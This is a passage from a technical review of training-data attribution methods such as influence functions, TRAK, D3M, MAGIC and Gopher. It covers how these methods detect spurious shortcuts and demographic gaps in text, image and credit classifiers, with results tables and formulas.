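| Embedding tuning | 82.2% | 87.5% |
| Fine-tuning without the shortcut | 85.0% | not tested |

Changing the influence scores therefore changed how the model generalised, which is good evidence that the gap had something to do with the shortcut. On text length, influence tuning cut the average gap from 0.093 to 0.035, which is 78% of the way to the model trained without prefixes, but it recovered only half of the lost accuracy. Once training targets the gap directly, a small gap is weaker evidence that the model has stopped using the prefix.

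Influence tuning also requires someone to suspect the prefix and record which sentences carry it. When Han and Tsvetkov supplied this information for only 5% of the sentences, or 75 in all, influence tuning reached 78.2%, about as good as adversarial training with the information for every sentence. However, the average excludes runs that failed to fit even the training data.

### Shared words in pairs of sentences

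In an earlier study, *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov examined a shortcut that arises without anyone planting it. They trained BERT on 10,000 sentence pairs to judge whether the first sentence implies the second, a task called natural language inference. Researchers already knew that models for this task tend to answer yes when the two sentences share many words.

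The model was tested on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. The training pairs that most strongly influenced the model's answers, whether for or against, also tended to have two sentences with many words in common. This tendency was about a fifth as strong on ordinary test pairs.

A model that relied on shared words would produce this pattern, but scores that favour training pairs resembling the test pair would too, since all the HANS pairs have complete word overlap. The tendency was also equally strong whether the model answered yes or no. Han and colleagues concluded that finding a feature in the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for showing that the model uses it.

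In a remove-and-retrain test, deleting the 10% of training pairs that most supported an answer lowered the model's confidence in it by 11.6 percentage points on average, while deleting a random 10% made almost no difference. The scores had identified pairs that mattered, but the test could not show that they mattered because of their shared words. If shared words were the reason, deleting other pairs with equally high overlap should also have lowered the model's confidence.

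### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

The same ambiguity affects an early positive result for images. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed every bird in a dataset on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network classified pictures of empty sky and empty forest with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

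Adebayo and colleagues mainly studied heatmaps, which highlight the parts of a test image that matter most for a prediction, but they also ran a small test of influence functions. For each of 50 test images, they took the 86 most influential training images, or 1% of the training set. On average, 91% of these had the planted background.

They gave no figure for chance, but birds and dogs were equally common, so a random selection would have matched a test image's background about half the time. A bigger problem is that the background and the animal always occurred together, with no exceptions like the long sentences that began with "Negative." A method that picked only training images of the same animal would score 100%, even for a model that ignored backgrounds. A few birds on bamboo would have helped to show whether the method was matching backgrounds or animals, although adding them could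 also have changed how much the model relied on each.

The evidence that the network used the backgrounds therefore comes from its accuracy on the empty scenes. The influence scores were consistent with this but added little. Adebayo and colleagues cautioned that influence functions needed much more testing.

### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would help an investigator detect a shortcut they did not already know about. They used three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each task, they marked the training images of one class with a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. For the hand X-rays, the marked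 class was pre-puberty.

They first checked that the models used these marks. They took images that a model did not classify as pre-puberty, added the tag, and counted how many the model then classified as pre-puberty. If more than 85% switched, they called the model spurious. A normal model had to stay below 10% for every mark and every class.

They then compared explanations in three ways:

- **Known signal:** does the explanation of a spurious model identify the mark when the test image contains it?
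- **Cause for concern:** on ordinary images without the mark, do explanations of a spurious model differ from those of a normal model? If they do not, nothing would alert an investigator who has only ordinary images.
- **False alarm:** on images with the mark, do explanations of a normal model look like those of a spurious model? If they do, an investigator might blame a mark that the model ignores.

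Influence functions gave encouraging results when the spurious signal was known. For test images that contained the mark, the top-ranked training images were more likely to contain it if the model relied on the mark than if it didn't. This held for the tag, the stripes and the blur, whereas heatmaps mostly failed on blur. Attribution to training data has an advantage here, because training images that share a property can be counted even if the property doesn't occupy a particular spot.

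On ordinary images, though, a statistical test showed no difference between spurious and normal models. It also showed none in the false-alarm comparison. By the study's definition, that result suggests a risk of false alarms, although Adebayo and colleagues treated the same outcome as reassuring for another type of explanation.

These tests measured the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the test image's own class, not whether those images carried the tag. The share rose in spurious models because only one class carries the tag, so a model that matches images by tag also matches them by class. An investigator who saw a pre-puberty X-ray linked almost entirely to other pre-puberty X-rays might conclude that the model was sound. Adebayo and colleagues warned that the measure could give "illusory confidence" in a spurious model. The measure is also coarse, so the ranked images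 may contain clues even when it shows no difference.

The influence scores had another weakness. To save computation, Adebayo and colleagues calculated them on simple linear models trained to imitate each network. The linear models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the networks' outputs, so the linear models may not have captured everything that distinguished a spurious network from a normal one.

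They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some knew about the possible shortcuts, while others did not. They saw either influential training images, a heatmap, results from TCAV or no explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user chooses to test, such as a hospital tag. These were the median ratings:

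| Explanation | Normal model, shortcuts not mentioned | Spurious model, shortcuts not mentioned | Normal model, shortcuts mentioned | Spurious model, shortcuts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

People who saw influential training images gave every model a median of 3. Those who were not told about shortcuts rated both the spurious model and the normal model lower than people who saw no explanation did, and by the same amount. The training images seem to have made them warier of both models without helping them tell which was faulty. The only people who clearly rejected the spurious model were those who knew about the shortcuts and used TCAV.

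The 2020 and 2022 results are compatible. In the bird-and-dog test, every test image had a planted background and the researchers counted that background, so nobody had to choose the right image or notice the right feature. The later study tested what happens when researchers don't know which image or feature to look at. Its practical advice is therefore to start from a test image that contains the suspected shortcut when using influence functions to confirm it.

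### Marking the region inside a training image

A list of influential images leaves the investigator to guess which part of each one matters. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, narrowed the search by producing a heatmap of the training image. Their method scores each training image for a given test image by the cosine between the two loss gradients. It then asks how the score would respond to a small change in each pixel of the training image:

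map = gradient of score(training image, test image) with respect to the training image's pixels.

Because such maps are noisy, the researchers averaged each one over 50 slightly altered copies of the training image. The map also depends on the test image. For one training photograph of a person and a dog, the map highlighted the person when the test image showed a person, and the dog when it showed a dog.

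To test whether the method could expose a shortcut, researchers trained a network to tell sheep from cows and put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep. They left the test images unaltered. The network learned to use the square and often mistook sheep without it for cows.

An ordinary heatmap of one misclassified sheep image highlighted the sheep and could not have highlighted the square, which was missing from the test image. The most influential training images showed sheep with the square, and the training-image map highlighted the square.

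Here the investigator starts with an ordinary image and does not need to suspect anything. Influence functions failed in this situation in the 2022 study. But the evidence is thin. Bacha and George displayed only one example, with a bright, compact mark, and did not ask people who were unaware of the square to find it. They also did not show the map for a network that ignored the square. That control matters because Adebayo and colleagues found that ordinary heatmaps often highlighted a mark that the model was not using.

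Bacha and George ran a larger test on small pictures of dogs, ships and cars, adding a coloured patch to between 0% and 100% of the training images of dogs. As the patch became more common, the network relied on it more, and a growing share of the brightest pixels in the maps fell inside the patch. But they added the patch to test images of ships, so they were again confirming a shortcut they knew about. That share may also have grown partly because more training images contained a patch to highlight.

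They checked separately that the highlighted pixels matter for training. For 1,000 pairs of a training and a test image, they kept only the brightest pixels of the training image, replaced the rest with an average colour, and trained for one more step. Keeping the top 10% of pixels lowered the loss on the test image by 0.156, compared with 0.083 for a random 10% and 0.218 for the whole image. The advantage over random pixels was statistically clear when up to 60% of pixels were kept. However, keeping 20% lowered the loss by only 0.078, half as much as keeping 10%, so the benefit did not rise steadily with the share of pixels kept. A single step is also weak evidence of what would happen if the network trained from scratch without those pixels.

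Training Feature Attribution therefore partly solves the problem of finding an unknown shortcut, because it can point to a suspicious region in a training image even when the test image doesn't contain it. The investigator still has to recognise the region as spurious, which is easier for a red square than for a blurred background. The investigator also needs test images on which the shortcut fails. If every sheep in the test set had also had the red square, the network would have made few errors to investigate.

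### Searching for a shortcut nobody suspects

The idea of highlighting features inside training examples comes from work on text. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021), Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues planted adjectives, first names or pronouns in film reviews so that these words predicted whether a review was positive. They tested the highlighting on nine graduate students, who were not told the planted words and tried to identify them by looking at reviews that the model had misclassified. The students could also test their guesses on the model.

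When the students saw only influential training reviews, they identified 3.7% of the planted words, and most gave up early. Highlighting words in the misclassified review raised this to 31.6%, and highlighting words in the influential training reviews raised it to 47.0%. The study was small, and the students knew to look for individual words, which made the search much easier than it would be for someone who didn't know what kind of shortcut to expect. Even so, the results suggest that much of the difficulty is in interpreting the influential examples, not only in finding them.

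Pezeshkpour and colleagues also used the method on tweets labelled for hate speech, in which they had planted no shortcuts. Reading influential tweets revealed no obvious problem, but highlighting words within them pointed to "white", "you" and the exclamation mark, among others. They then tested "white" in a way that does not depend on the attribution scores. Hiding it changed the model's prediction in 33% of the tweets that contained it, compared with 1.8% for a random word. They considered the method's biggest limitation to be that it needs a suitable set of test examples. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) may help with this, because it presents an automatic way to group test examples that depend on similar training examples.

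More recent work on unknown shortcuts in text does not use influence scores. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) give a language model unlabelled training examples and ask it to propose surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that tests whether a text contains the pattern. They keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. They then have another language model edit texts to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning, and check whether the classifier's prediction shifts.

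On natural language inference, the procedure rediscovered the shared-word shortcut that Han and colleagues had looked for, along with a tendency to treat negation as a sign of contradiction. The edits confirmed that BERT used nine of ten candidate patterns, while RoBERTa, a related model trained on the same data, used six. So a model doesn't necessarily learn a correlation that is present in its training data. On a sentiment task, the edits confirmed none of the candidates, which is some evidence that the procedure doesn't find shortcuts everywhere.

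Editing shows that a classifier uses a pattern but not which training examples caused it to. The two approaches could be combined, because the code that Ravuru and Srivastava generate can label every training example as having the pattern or not, and Han and Tsvetkov's test needs those labels. An investigator who had not suspected the pattern in advance could then check whether examples with it have more influence than others of the same class.

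## Age and gender in face photographs: removing the examples that harm one group

Gender is visible in most faces, so it can serve as a shortcut for classifying them as old or young without anyone adding one. *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, the published version of the D3M study by Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, controlled only how well gender predicted age. Its training set, CelebA-Age, has about 40,000 photographs of old men and young women and about 10,000 of old women and young men. A network trained on all of them had a worst-group accuracy of 56.7%, which is its accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of age and gender it handles worst. Guessing would give about 50%.

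The simplest remedy is to balance the groups by deleting photographs of old men and young women at random until all groups are the same size. This would discard 30,000 of the 50,000 photographs, and every photograph would first need a gender label. D3M needs gender labels only for a small validation set. It estimates how each training photograph affects the model's performance on each group, deletes the photographs that most harm the groups on which the model performs worst, and retrains the model.

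### Predicting an output from the training set

D3M builds on datamodels, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2022. A datamodel predicts what a network would output on one test image if it had trained on only part of the training set. In D3M the output is the soft margin, f = log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. For a test image z and a subset D of the training examples, a linear datamodel predicts

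f(z) after training on D ≈ Σ τ(z)ᵢ, summed over the examples i in D.

Each coefficient τ(z)ᵢ is example i's attribution score for z.

The direct way to find the coefficients is to draw m random subsets S₁ to Sₘ, train a network on each, record its margin on z, and run a regression. The regression chooses the coefficients that minimise

(1/m) Σⱼ [ predicted margin for Sⱼ − actual margin for Sⱼ ]² + λ Σᵢ |τ(z)ᵢ|,

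where the last term pushes most coefficients to zero. This needs no Hessian and no assumption that training has converged, since every data point in the regression comes from an actual training run. ICLR Blogposts' *Unraveling The Impact of Training Samples* describes a result on CIFAR-10 in which the predictions for new subsets had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual margins. However, each of those margins was an average over 100 networks, and the fit was visibly less linear without the averaging.

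Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) say in *TRAK* that the regression takes tens or even hundreds of thousands of training runs. Their own method estimates the coefficients from the gradients of far fewer networks.

### How TRAK estimates the coefficients

TRAK turns a neural network into a logistic regression, for which statisticians already had a good formula for the effect of leaving out one example. It has five steps:

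1. Replace the margin with a straight-line approximation around the trained parameters θ*: f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ*) + ∇f(z; θ*)ᵀ(θ − θ*). The network now behaves like a logistic regression whose input features are the entries of the gradient.
2. Shorten the gradients, which have one entry per parameter. Multiplying by a random matrix P gives a much shorter vector, φ(z) = Pᵀ∇f(z; θ*). Random projections roughly preserve the dot products between gradients, and the remaining steps depend only on those.
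3. Apply the leave-one-out formula for logistic regression, without two terms that made little difference in practice:

   τ(z)ᵢ = φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(zᵢ) (1 − pᵢ).

The rows of Φ are the shortened gradients of all the training examples, and pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label of training example i. The method repeats this calculation for several networks, each trained on a random part of the data, and averages the results. Jain and colleagues used 100 networks. The method then moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets those that would cross zero to zero. This last step assumes that only a few training examples matter for any one prediction.

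Step 3 is close to the influence function derived for the dogs and fish. The gradient of the loss on a training example is −(1 − pᵢ)∇f(zᵢ), and ΦᵀΦ takes the place of the Hessian, as a simplified Gauss-Newton matrix. (Jain and colleagues print the last factor with the test image's probability. That must be a slip, because the factor comes from the training example's loss.)

The factor multiplies a photograph's score by 0.01 when the network gives the photograph's label a probability of 0.99, and by 0.8 when that probability is only 0.2. Photographs with wrong labels will therefore often have large scores, whether or not they have anything to do with gender.

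### The group alignment score

TRAK gives each training photograph one coefficient for every validation image. D3M averages these within each group g to get τ(g)ᵢ, the estimated effect of photograph i on the group's average margin. It then combines the groups into one group alignment score:

Aᵢ = Σ_g w_g τ(g)ᵢ, with w_g = exp(ℓ_g) / Σ_h exp(ℓ_h),

where ℓ_g is the original model's average loss on group g. The weights add up to 1, and groups with a higher loss count for more.

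Suppose that there are two groups, with losses of 0.2 and 1.2. Their exponentials are 1.22 and 3.32, so the weights are about 0.27 and 0.73. A photograph that raises the first group's margin by 0.04 and lowers the second's by 0.03 has a score of

0.27 × 0.04 − 0.73 × 0.03 ≈ −0.011.

D3M deletes every photograph with a negative score, so it deletes this one. With equal weights, the score would have been +0.005 and D3M would have kept the photograph. Jain and colleagues could also have counted only the worst group, but they point out that a model may do badly on more than one group.

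D3M's alignment score is designed to find photographs that hurt the model's performance on the weaker groups, not to measure how each photograph affects the gap between groups. For example, D3M keeps a photograph with coefficients of 0.04 and 0.01 because it helps both groups, even though it widens the gap. It deletes a photograph with a coefficient of −0.02 for each group, which has no effect on the gap. This approach is sensible for repairing a classifier, but someone who wants to explain the gap should look at the two group coefficients separately.

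The cutoff at zero relies on TRAK getting the sign right even for small scores. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, proved that TRAK's approximations can scramble the exact ranking of training examples while keeping strong influences well separated from weak ones. Their main theorems cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, so they don't apply directly to a face classifier. If the same pattern holds for face classifiers, the photographs with the most negative scores are probably harmful, but the sign of a score close to zero means little. Averaging over many validation images should help somewhat.

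### What a high linear datamodeling score establishes

Park and colleagues also proposed the usual test for such coefficients, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). For one test image, it takes four steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the training set, all of the same size.
2. Train on each subset and record the margin on the test image.
3. Predict each margin by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset.
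4. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and recorded margins.

The reported LDS is the average over many test images. Park and colleagues trained 500 networks, five on each of 100 subsets that each contained half of the training data. On this test TRAK did about as well as datamodels while using, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation. A replication with 90 networks, published in ICLR Blogposts, showed only a limited linear correlation between TRAK's predictions and the actual margins.

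LDS is still the standard measure in late 2026, but it depends on how many networks the researchers train. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that random variation between training runs pushes it towards zero. If λ is the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance between subsets, then with R networks per subset

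measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R).

They derive this for ordinary correlation and find that it also works well for rank correlation. On CIFAR-10 they estimate λ at 3.43, so with the usual five networks a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as about 0.39. On two language tasks λ was below 0.4 and the effect was small. Their correction estimates the noise from as few as two networks per subset and reproduces the usual five-network score with two to five times fewer training runs.

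Even an accurate LDS is weaker evidence about a difference between groups than it seems, because it tests predictions for one image at a time. Suppose that the margins of old men and old women vary across subsets through a shared part, with a standard deviation of 3, and a second part that raises one margin and lowers the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Scores that captured the shared part perfectly but missed the second part would have a correlation of 0.95 with each group's margin, yet they would predict that the gap never changes. Researchers could detect this by computing the LDS for the gap itself, which requires no extra training because the same networks supply both margins.

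LDS can't validate D3M's cutoff either. Adding 0.01 to every example's score would change which photographs have negative scores, but it wouldn't change the ranking of subsets, because they are all the same size and every prediction would rise equally.

Random subsets are also very different from the subset D3M creates. In a random half of CelebA-Age, old women and young men nearly always make up between 19.6% and 20.4% of the photographs. Deleting 10,000 photographs of old men and young women raises the share of old women and young men to 25%. The LDS therefore tests the scores on training sets in which gender predicts age almost exactly as well as in the full dataset, although D3M needs scores that are accurate when gender predicts age less well.

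The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests an attribution method by adding up the scores of individual examples, which can mislead if the effects of deleting them don't simply add up. *Concept-TRAK* (2025), which traces concepts in image generators, rejects LDS for common attributes for this reason. When an attribute appears in over half of the training images, removing some of them may have little effect until enough are gone, and then the effect rises sharply. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) adds that two datasets can have identical individual scores even though their examples interact differently, so a test that adds up those scores can't distinguish them.

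### MAGIC and sketched metadifferentiation

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) compute the influence function exactly by differentiating a test loss backwards through every training step. When they removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, while the best existing methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, scored about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a small language model, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the others did no better than chance.

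The comparison is somewhat unfair to TRAK. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the starting weights and the order of the data, so the task was to predict how one particular network would change. TRAK averages over networks to predict the average outcome, and even a perfect prediction of the average would miss anything specific to one run. Park and colleagues had tested it on averages, with half of the data removed. Still, a lead of 0.7 is large, and anyone investigating a classifier already in use wants to know about that particular network.

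MAGIC becomes less accurate as more training data is removed, because it extrapolates linearly from the full training set. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) measured its LDS on CIFAR-10 as 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. D3M removes a much larger share of CelebA-Age, about 20%.

The other drawback is computation. Each test image requires its own backward pass through training, which takes three to five times as long as training the network. Chen and colleagues reduce this by using the fact that one pass can handle any weighted combination of test losses. Their September 2026 paper presents two ways of choosing a few combinations and estimating every image's scores from them. One, MAGE, aims to reconstruct the whole table of scores, and the other, SPELL, aims for a high LDS. For 500 test images and a random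 1% of CIFAR-10 removed, these were the results:

| Method | Backward passes | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 50 | 0.24 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.34 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 |

Chen and colleagues did not include TRAK among their baselines. SPELL's scores are higher than the 0.25 that Ilyas and Engstrom found for existing methods on the same dataset and type of network, but the comparison is rough because the test images and training details differ.

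For a question about two groups, though, the number of test images may not matter. The difference between two average margins is a weighted combination, and so is D3M's alignment score once the group losses are known. A single pass could therefore give the exact influence of every training photograph on the gap, using the compute of three to five training runs, whereas TRAK as used in D3M needs 100 networks. The result would describe only one network, and the training procedure would have to be smooth enough for small changes in an example's weight to have predictable effects. Sometimes the procedure has to be altered to make it smooth enough.

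### Worst-group accuracy after removal

Jain and colleagues tested D3M on CelebA-Age and three other tasks. In CelebA-Blond, the model has to recognise blond hair, and 94% of the blond people in the training set are women. Waterbirds contains pictures of water birds and land birds, mostly against matching backgrounds. MultiNLI is a natural language inference task in which words such as "not" are more common when one sentence contradicts the other.

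They compared D3M with several alternatives. DFR retrains only the last layer, on a balanced validation set. Balancing can mean deleting examples from the larger groups or sampling the groups equally often during training. GroupDRO trains the model to minimise its loss on whichever group is doing worst. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| Method | Group labels needed | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
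|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 56.7% | 45.9% | 57.9% | 67.2% |
| D3M | Validation | 75.6% | 90.0% | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| DFR | Validation | 70.4% | 88.4% | 89.0% | 74.7% |
| Balancing by deletion | Training and validation | 68.5% | 88.3% | 85.5% | 67.8% |
| Balancing by sampling | Training and validation | 75.6% | 88.4% | 81.2% | 68.4% |
| GroupDRO | Training and validation | 74.8% | 90.6% | 72.5% | 77.7% |

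D3M beat balancing by deletion on all four tasks. It beat GroupDRO by a wide margin on Waterbirds, and the two were within two points of each other on the other tasks. Small differences shouldn't count for much, since the table has no error margins and the paper's appendix gives D3M's MultiNLI result as 75.5% where the table has 76.0%. DFR leads on Waterbirds because it trains on the validation set, which has 133 examples of the worst group, while the training set has only 56.

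On CelebA-Age, D3M also raised average accuracy over the four groups from 78.0% to 81.1%. Together with the worst-group figures, this implies that average accuracy on the other three groups fell from about 85% to 83%, so nearly all of the narrowing of the gap came from improvement in the worst group.

D3M and competing methods all depend on someone choosing the right groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested GroupDRO and resampling with different ways of dividing the same data into groups. Some divisions improved worst-group accuracy, and others made it lower than with ordinary training.

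### Finding the groups automatically

AUTO-D3M is a version for cases where nobody knows the groups. It assumes that a meaningful group of test images relies on different training examples from the rest. For each label, it works as follows:

1. Stack the TRAK scores into a table, with one row for each validation image and one column for each training example.
2. Find the table's first principal component, which is the direction in which the rows differ most.
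3. Divide the validation images according to how far they lie along this direction, so that the group with lower accuracy contains 35% of them.
4. Run D3M with the two halves of this division as the groups.

Without any group labels, AUTO-D3M reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.0% on CelebA-Age, 83.8% on CelebA-Blond, 81.0% on Waterbirds and 75.0% on MultiNLI. For MultiNLI, Jain and colleagues had to look through the components themselves and pick one that separated sentences with negation from those without. The choice of 35% is arbitrary. The method also can't work for every possible group, because if any set of images can count as a group, the images that a model gets wrong are a group with an accuracy of zero.

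Jain and colleagues then applied AUTO-D3M to ImageNet, where they had not prepared a shortcut. For seven of its thousand classes, they looked at the images at either end of the first component. The component separated images of tench, a freshwater fish, by whether a person was present, and images of cauliflower by whether it was cooked. Earlier studies had found the same difficult subgroups by other means, which is good evidence that the components reflect something real.

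They also ran ordinary D3M on ImageNet, after sorting the validation images by hand according to the difference they had seen. These are the worst-group accuracies for four classes:

| Class | Difference between the groups | Ordinary training | D3M, groups sorted by hand | AUTO-D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wolf | Colour of coat | 22.6% | 52.4% | 39.3% |
| Tench | Person in the picture | 78.1% | 86.9% | 80.0% |
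| Cauliflower | Cooked or uncooked | 63.6% | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Strawberry | On a plate or not | 35.6% | 51.9% | 50.5% |

Overall ImageNet accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of its original 64.0%. Each class has only 50 test images, so one more correct answer would raise the accuracy of a group of 20 by five points. The hand-sorted groups did better in all four classes, especially the red wolf, which suggests that the component divides the images roughly correctly and a person can improve the division.

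AUTO-D3M therefore makes some progress towards finding a shortcut that nobody suspected, which proved so difficult in the X-ray tests. It has an advantage over a list of influential images for one prediction, because it compares many test images and shows where they differ. To explain the model's behaviour, a person still has to look at the two ends of the component and say what the difference is, although this step isn't needed for deleting images.

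### Did the deleted photographs cause the gap?

The deleted photographs as a set contributed to the gap in the counterfactual sense, since a network trained without them has a smaller gap. It is harder to show that these particular photographs were responsible, because deleting any large number of old men and young women makes gender a less reliable guide to age.

Jain and colleagues addressed this by also deleting old men and young women at random. D3M fixed most of the problem with about 10,000 deletions, whereas full balancing takes 30,000, so the choice of photographs mattered. But the random control matches only the total number of deletions, so D3M may have done better partly because it removed more of one majority group than of the other.

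CelebA records features such as hair colour and eyebrows, and Jain and colleagues averaged D3M's alignment score over each combination of feature and age. Five combinations had the most negative averages: young people with grey or blond hair, and old people with sideburns, bushy eyebrows or a five o'clock shadow. Deleting all photographs in these five categories raised worst-group accuracy to 68.4%, achieving about 60% of D3M's improvement. The categories are therefore a useful description of the harmful photographs, but sideburns and stubble mostly belong to men, so removing old people who have them is partly a way of removing old men.

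Many of the photographs in these categories also had labelling errors. The only error Jain and colleagues describe is platinum blond hair labelled as grey, which could not have misled the classifier because it was not trained on the hair labels. Wrong age labels could have misled it, and TRAK tends to give photographs with such labels large scores. If D3M removed many of these photographs, some of the improvement may have come from removing wrong labels and had little to do with gender. Correcting the age labels and retraining on all the photographs would show how much of the improvement came from fixing labels.

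The result is also weak evidence about the effect of any single photograph, because D3M deleted thousands at once, including many with scores near zero. Some of the deleted photographs may have had no effect or even helped.

Balancing by sampling also reached 75.6% on CelebA-Age, without singling out any photographs within a group. The gap depends equally on the surplus of old men and young women and on the shortage of old women and young men, so changing either can close it. Closing the gap with one remedy therefore doesn't show that what it targets is the only cause.

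Researchers could learn more by starting with a balanced training set, adding the photographs that D3M deleted, and measuring how much of the gap returns. They would compare this with the effect of adding the same number of other photographs with the same mix of ages and genders. If the model learns the shortcut more strongly from the deleted photographs than from others like them, adding the deleted ones should bring back more of the gap.

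## Credit and income data: explaining a gap between demographic groups

D3M selects photographs by their scores, and Jain and colleagues needed a separate analysis to describe what the harmful ones had in common. Loan and income records have named columns, such as age, job and marital status, so a method can search directly for a description of the harmful records. *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* (Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) presents Gopher, a system that does this. Given a gap between two demographic groups, Gopher searches for a subset of the training data, such as "women aged 45 or over", whose removal would shrink the gap.

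### Three ways to measure the gap

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for credit, and 50 people in each group would repay. A classifier approves 60 men, of whom 45 would repay, and 40 women, of whom 35 would repay. Gopher supports three fairness measures, each a difference between the groups:

| Measure | What it compares | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of all applicants who get approval | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
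| Equal opportunity | Share of those who would repay who get approval | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Predictive parity | Share of approved applicants who would repay | 0.75 | 0.875 | −0.125 |

The predictive parity gap has the opposite sign because approved women are more likely to repay than approved men. A training example that narrows one gap can therefore widen another, and an explanation holds only for the measure it was computed for.

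A contrast score works for statistical parity and equal opportunity, which compare averages over fixed sets of people. Predictive parity compares approved applicants, and that set changes with the model, so the score has to be computed from the gradient of the whole gap.

A yes-or-no decision usually stays the same when the parameters change slightly, so its gradient is zero. Influence methods therefore replace the decision with something smooth, such as the predicted probability. The gap measured this way can shrink without any decision changing, for instance if women's predicted probabilities rise from 0.30 to 0.45 and the cutoff is 0.50.

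### The influence of a subset

Pradhan and colleagues define the causal responsibility of a subset S as the fraction of the gap that disappears when the model trains without it. If F is the gap,

R(S) = [F(trained with S) − F(trained without S)] / F(trained with S).

The responsibility of a subset S of the training data is the fraction of the gap that disappears when S is removed. If removing S cuts the gap from 0.20 to 0.09, S has a responsibility of 0.55. S is called a root cause if removing it shrinks the gap without reversing it.

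Retraining for every possible subset would take too long, so Gopher estimates the change with influence functions. The simplest estimate takes F as the measured behaviour and adds up the effects of removing each example:

F(trained without S) − F(trained with S) ≈ (1/n) ∇F(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ Σ ∇L(z, θ̂), summed over the examples z in S.

### Why adding up single-example scores can mislead

Removing one of several similar records changes the model little, because the others remain. The sum of these individual effects is therefore small, even if removing the whole subset would change the model a lot.

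Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, derived a correction. Let the subset U make up a share p of the training data. Raise the weight of its examples by a fraction ε, and lower the other weights so that the total stays the same. The parameters then change by approximately

εθ₁ + ε²θ₂, with θ₂ = (p / (1 − p)) (I − H⁻¹H_U) θ₁.

θ₁ is the sum of the individual examples' effects on the parameters, divided by 1 − p, I is the identity matrix, and H_U is the average Hessian over the subset. Deleting the subset means setting ε to −1. Gopher multiplies the resulting parameter change by ∇F(θ̂)ᵀ to estimate the change in the gap.

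The correction is zero if the subset has the same average curvature as the full training set. Suppose the subset makes up 5% of the data but has eight times the average curvature along one direction, because few other records contain information about the corresponding feature. The correction then increases the estimated change along that direction by 37%. With a squared-error loss, the true change would be 58% larger than the first-order estimate, so the correction recovers most of the shortfall.

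In a logistic regression on handwritten digits, the correction improved the correlation with retraining by over 55% when half the training examples were removed. For deep networks, Basu and colleagues found that neither version gave good estimates across different groups.

Koh, Ang and colleagues had found in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) that simply adding up the influences of individual examples was more useful than the theory suggested. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets, including the hospital patients and the dogs and fish from Koh and Liang's earlier study. For each dataset they built 1,700 subsets, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. Some subsets shared a feature value, some were clusters of similar examples, and others were random or had especially high or low influence. They then retrained the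 model without each subset in turn.

The rank correlation between the summed influence and the actual effect ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. The sums usually had the right sign but were too small, except for subsets with negative influence on the test loss. Koh and colleagues constructed counterexamples, so neither pattern is guaranteed.

Their result supports using sums to find subsets with large effects. It gives less support for using them to choose between subsets of similar size, because the subsets in the experiment varied a hundredfold in size and larger ones probably tend to have larger effects. Gopher has to compare subsets of similar size, so it uses the second-order estimate. On a small credit dataset, Pradhan and colleagues found that this estimate was closer than the sum to the results of retraining. But for a neural network trained on income data, the second-order estimate was far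 too low.

### Searching for a description

A pattern in Gopher is a list of conditions that all have to hold, such as "female" and "aged 45 or over". The search works as follows:

1. List every single condition that covers at least a minimum share of the training data, usually 5%.
2. Merge pairs of patterns into longer ones. Keep a merged pattern only if it still covers 5% of the data and has a higher estimated responsibility than both of the patterns it came from.
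3. Divide each pattern's responsibility by the share of the data it covers, and rank the patterns by the result.
4. Go down the ranking and skip any pattern that overlaps too much with one already chosen.

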